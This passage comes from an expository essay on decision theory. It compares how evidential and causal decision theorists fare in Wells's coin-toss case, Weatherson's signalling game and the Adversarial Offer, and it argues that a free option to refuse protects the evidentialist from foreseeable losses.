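The evidentialist still earns less than the causalist who backs the Yankees every time, but she no longer loses.

The right to decline also exposes a weakness in the causalist's position. The two bets are mirror images, so their causal expectations add up to zero and at least one is always worth $0 or more, whatever he believes about the teams. If he still gives the Yankees a 90% chance, he will back them for an expected 70 cents even after a perfect predictor has told him that he will lose. In about a hundred games out of a thousand, he loses $2 that he could have kept by declining. He still comes out ahead because he wins the other 900 games. But a bookmaker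 who offered him only the games in which his bet was going to lose would be making something very close to the Adversarial Offer. If beliefs of exactly two to one ever left him indifferent between betting and declining, adding a cent to the possible winnings of both bets would make him prefer to bet.

### Wells's coin toss with a light

Wells wanted a case in which evidentialists and causalists have equal opportunities, so that better luck in the boxes cannot explain who gets rich. He starts with the box from his earlier coin-toss example, which contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice with equal probability. The agent can buy it for $3,000 or take it for free, and both theories recommend taking it for free. Wells then adds a predictor, who arrives after the box is full, predicts whether the agent will buy it, and sets a light:

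| | Predictor expects a purchase | Predictor expects the agent to take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Check in the box | Light on or off at random | Light on |
| Invoice in the box | Light off | Light on or off at random |

The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Take the simplest case, in which the predictor never errs. If Eva, an evidentialist, sees the light on, she reasons that buying would mean the predictor expected a purchase. The light could then be on only if the box held the check, so she would be sure of a $3,000 profit. Taking the box for free would leave a one in three chance of the invoice, and is worth

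2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 = $2,667.

If the light is off, buying is worth

1/3 × $3,000 − 2/3 × $7,000 = −$3,667,

while taking the box for free would mean a certain loss of $4,000. She buys in both cases, although paying $3,000 does nothing to the contents.

Eva can work all this out before she looks. Half of all boxes contain the check, whoever is playing, so if she always looked and then bought, she would lose an average of $2,000 a round. If she pays the fee, she will take the box for free and lose an average of $1,000, so she pays. Casey, a causalist, doesn't pay the $2,000 fee. She looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains an average of $1,000 a round.

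The results vary by $5,000 either way, so Eva still has about a 2% chance of being ahead after a hundred rounds, but over several hundred rounds a loss becomes nearly certain. Wells supposes that both players treat each round as a single decision and forget the earlier ones. Neither can learn from past rounds, but Eva can foresee her losses without remembering them.

One might excuse Eva because she cannot bind herself in advance. If she could write both decisions on a card and have someone else carry them out, EDT would tell her to skip the fee and take the box for free, as Casey does. Wells replies that Casey can't bind herself either and still makes money, so this inability cannot explain the difference between them. He concludes that EDT gives Eva irrational advice.

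In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed replies that Wells has not described a single decision problem in which evidentialists do worse than causalists with the same opportunities. He derives four possible problems from Wells's example and argues that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each. He also offers a case in which causalists have equal opportunities but end up poorer.

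According to Weatherson, Ahmed's main complaint is that Eva and Casey start with different evidence. Eva knows she will later choose as an evidentialist, and Casey knows she will later choose as a causalist, so the fee buys them different things. A causalist who expected to turn into an evidentialist before seeing the light would also pay the fee. Weatherson finds the complaint unfair because it would also rule out comparing one-boxers with two-boxers.

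Ahmed had already attacked the idea of opportunity behind such comparisons in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (2019). The paper describes cases in which a person acts on his own decision, but an unused device would have stopped him from doing otherwise. The usual view is that this person lacks the opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this view cannot also excuse the two-boxer by saying that he never had a chance of the million.

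Ahmed's complaint about differing evidence has some force when applied to the fee. It would equally excuse the causal buyer for paying 20 cents on Monday to avoid Tuesday's sale, because he knows what he will do on Tuesday. But it doesn't excuse the purchase on Tuesday, when no later choice remains.

Eva's fee closely resembles that Monday payment. Both agents pay to avoid their own later choice, and both could have done better by keeping the fee and then choosing differently. But Eva can't refuse the box outright. If she could leave at the start without paying, she would do so under EDT, because she expects a loss whether she pays or looks. She would then make $0 a round while Casey made $1,000. The causal buyer can refuse on Tuesday without paying, but under CDT he still buys.

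### Weatherson's signalling game

Weatherson's game removes the difference in evidence that Ahmed complains about. A fair coin lands, and Chooser sees the result but Demon does not. Chooser publicly says "Up" or "Down," and Demon then guesses how the coin landed. Before the game, Demon predicted with near-perfect accuracy what Chooser would say after heads and after tails. Chooser receives these amounts, in units of utility:

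| Coin and choice | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "Up," and Demon knows it. The theories differ only after tails. If Demon expected "Down" after tails, he treats "Up" as a sign of heads and "Down" as a sign of tails. If he expected "Up" in both cases, he learns nothing from hearing it and guesses at random, and he also guesses at random if "Down" surprises him. Chooser's expected payoffs after tails are then as follows:

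| | Demon expected Up after tails | Demon expected Down after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Say Up | 34 | 40 |
| Say Down | 22 | 44 |

An evidentialist compares the two results of a correct prediction, 34 for "Up" and 44 for "Down," and says "Down." She receives 44 after tails. But her "Up" now tells Demon that the coin landed heads, so she gets only 40 after heads, and she averages 42 over the whole game. Gallow's causal theory adds up each row and says "Up," because 34 + 40 is more than 22 + 44. Its follower always says "Up" and leaves Demon guessing, which gives an average of

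(40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

The evidentialist does better than Gallow's follower by 10 after tails, the only point where they choose differently. Gallow's follower makes up for this after heads, when both say "Up" but Demon learns less from his answer than from the evidentialist's.

Not every version of CDT wins this game. Weatherson lists several theories that recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem but disagree here. Arntzenius's theory agrees with EDT in recommending "Down," another group permits either answer, and on Joyce's the answer depends on how likely Chooser thought each option when deliberation began. The ranking of CDT and EDT also depends on a payoff that doesn't affect what either recommends after tails. If we replace the payoff of 400 with any positive amount below 60, EDT has the higher average. Weatherson wants to show that evidentialists cannot consistently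 use average riches as their test, rather than to refute EDT.

No one can lose in this game, because every payoff is zero or more. If each round had a fee of 100 units, the evidentialist would lose 58 per round on average, but only if she had to play. If she could refuse, she would stay out because she expects a payoff of only 42, while Gallow's follower would enter and gain 27 on average.

### Why a free refusal protects the evidentialist

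Each of the evidentialist's losses disappeared once she could refuse for nothing, and there is a general reason for this. Suppose that at her last decision she can always take a sure amount c, such as the $0 for refusing a box. Whatever she has learned by then, EDT recommends an act with a conditional expectation of at least c. If she knows how she will choose, her earlier forecast is the average of those later values:

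forecast = Σ P(I) × V(best act given I) ≥ c,

where the sum covers every piece of information I that she might receive. She will pay to change what she learns only if she forecasts an even better result after paying. If her probabilities match the actual frequencies, her average over many rounds won't fall below c.

CDT gives no such protection. The values the box buyer later acts on are all $0.50 or more, so his forecast of −$0.25 cannot be their average.

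The proof assumes that the evidentialist remembers what she has learned and updates on it in the ordinary way. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite a 2015 Dutch book by Conitzer against evidential decision theorists in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where someone wakes without knowing whether she has already woken once and forgotten it. EDT therefore has at least one alleged case of voluntary sure loss, but that case depends on memory loss, while the buyer of the boxes can lose even if she remembers everything.

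### How the cases compare

| Case and agent | Ends below zero? | Could refuse for free? | Foresees a loss when choosing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Offer, causal buyer | Yes, by $0.25 a round | Yes | Yes in his forecast, though he values the purchase at $0.50 or more |
| Payments for following a rival theory | No, only earns less | Not relevant, since she pays nothing | No loss to foresee |
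| Transparent boxes, evidentialist | No, gains $1 | Yes, but would lose the $1 | No loss to foresee |
| Yankees v. Red Sox, evidentialist | Yes, by $0.70 a game | No | Yes before the series, and after bad news |
| Wells's coin toss, evidentialist | Yes, by $1,000 a round | No | Yes |
| Weatherson's game, evidentialist | No, gains 42 units | Not part of the game | No loss to foresee |

Yankees v. Red Sox and Wells's coin toss are only partly parallel to the Adversarial Offer. They show that an evidentialist can also face a foreseeable, near-certain loss, so losing money over a thousand rounds doesn't by itself refute CDT. But the evidentialist loses in those games only because she has to play, and EDT would have her decline if she could do so for free. The causal buyer can decline for free in every round of the Adversarial Offer, yet CDT recommends buying.
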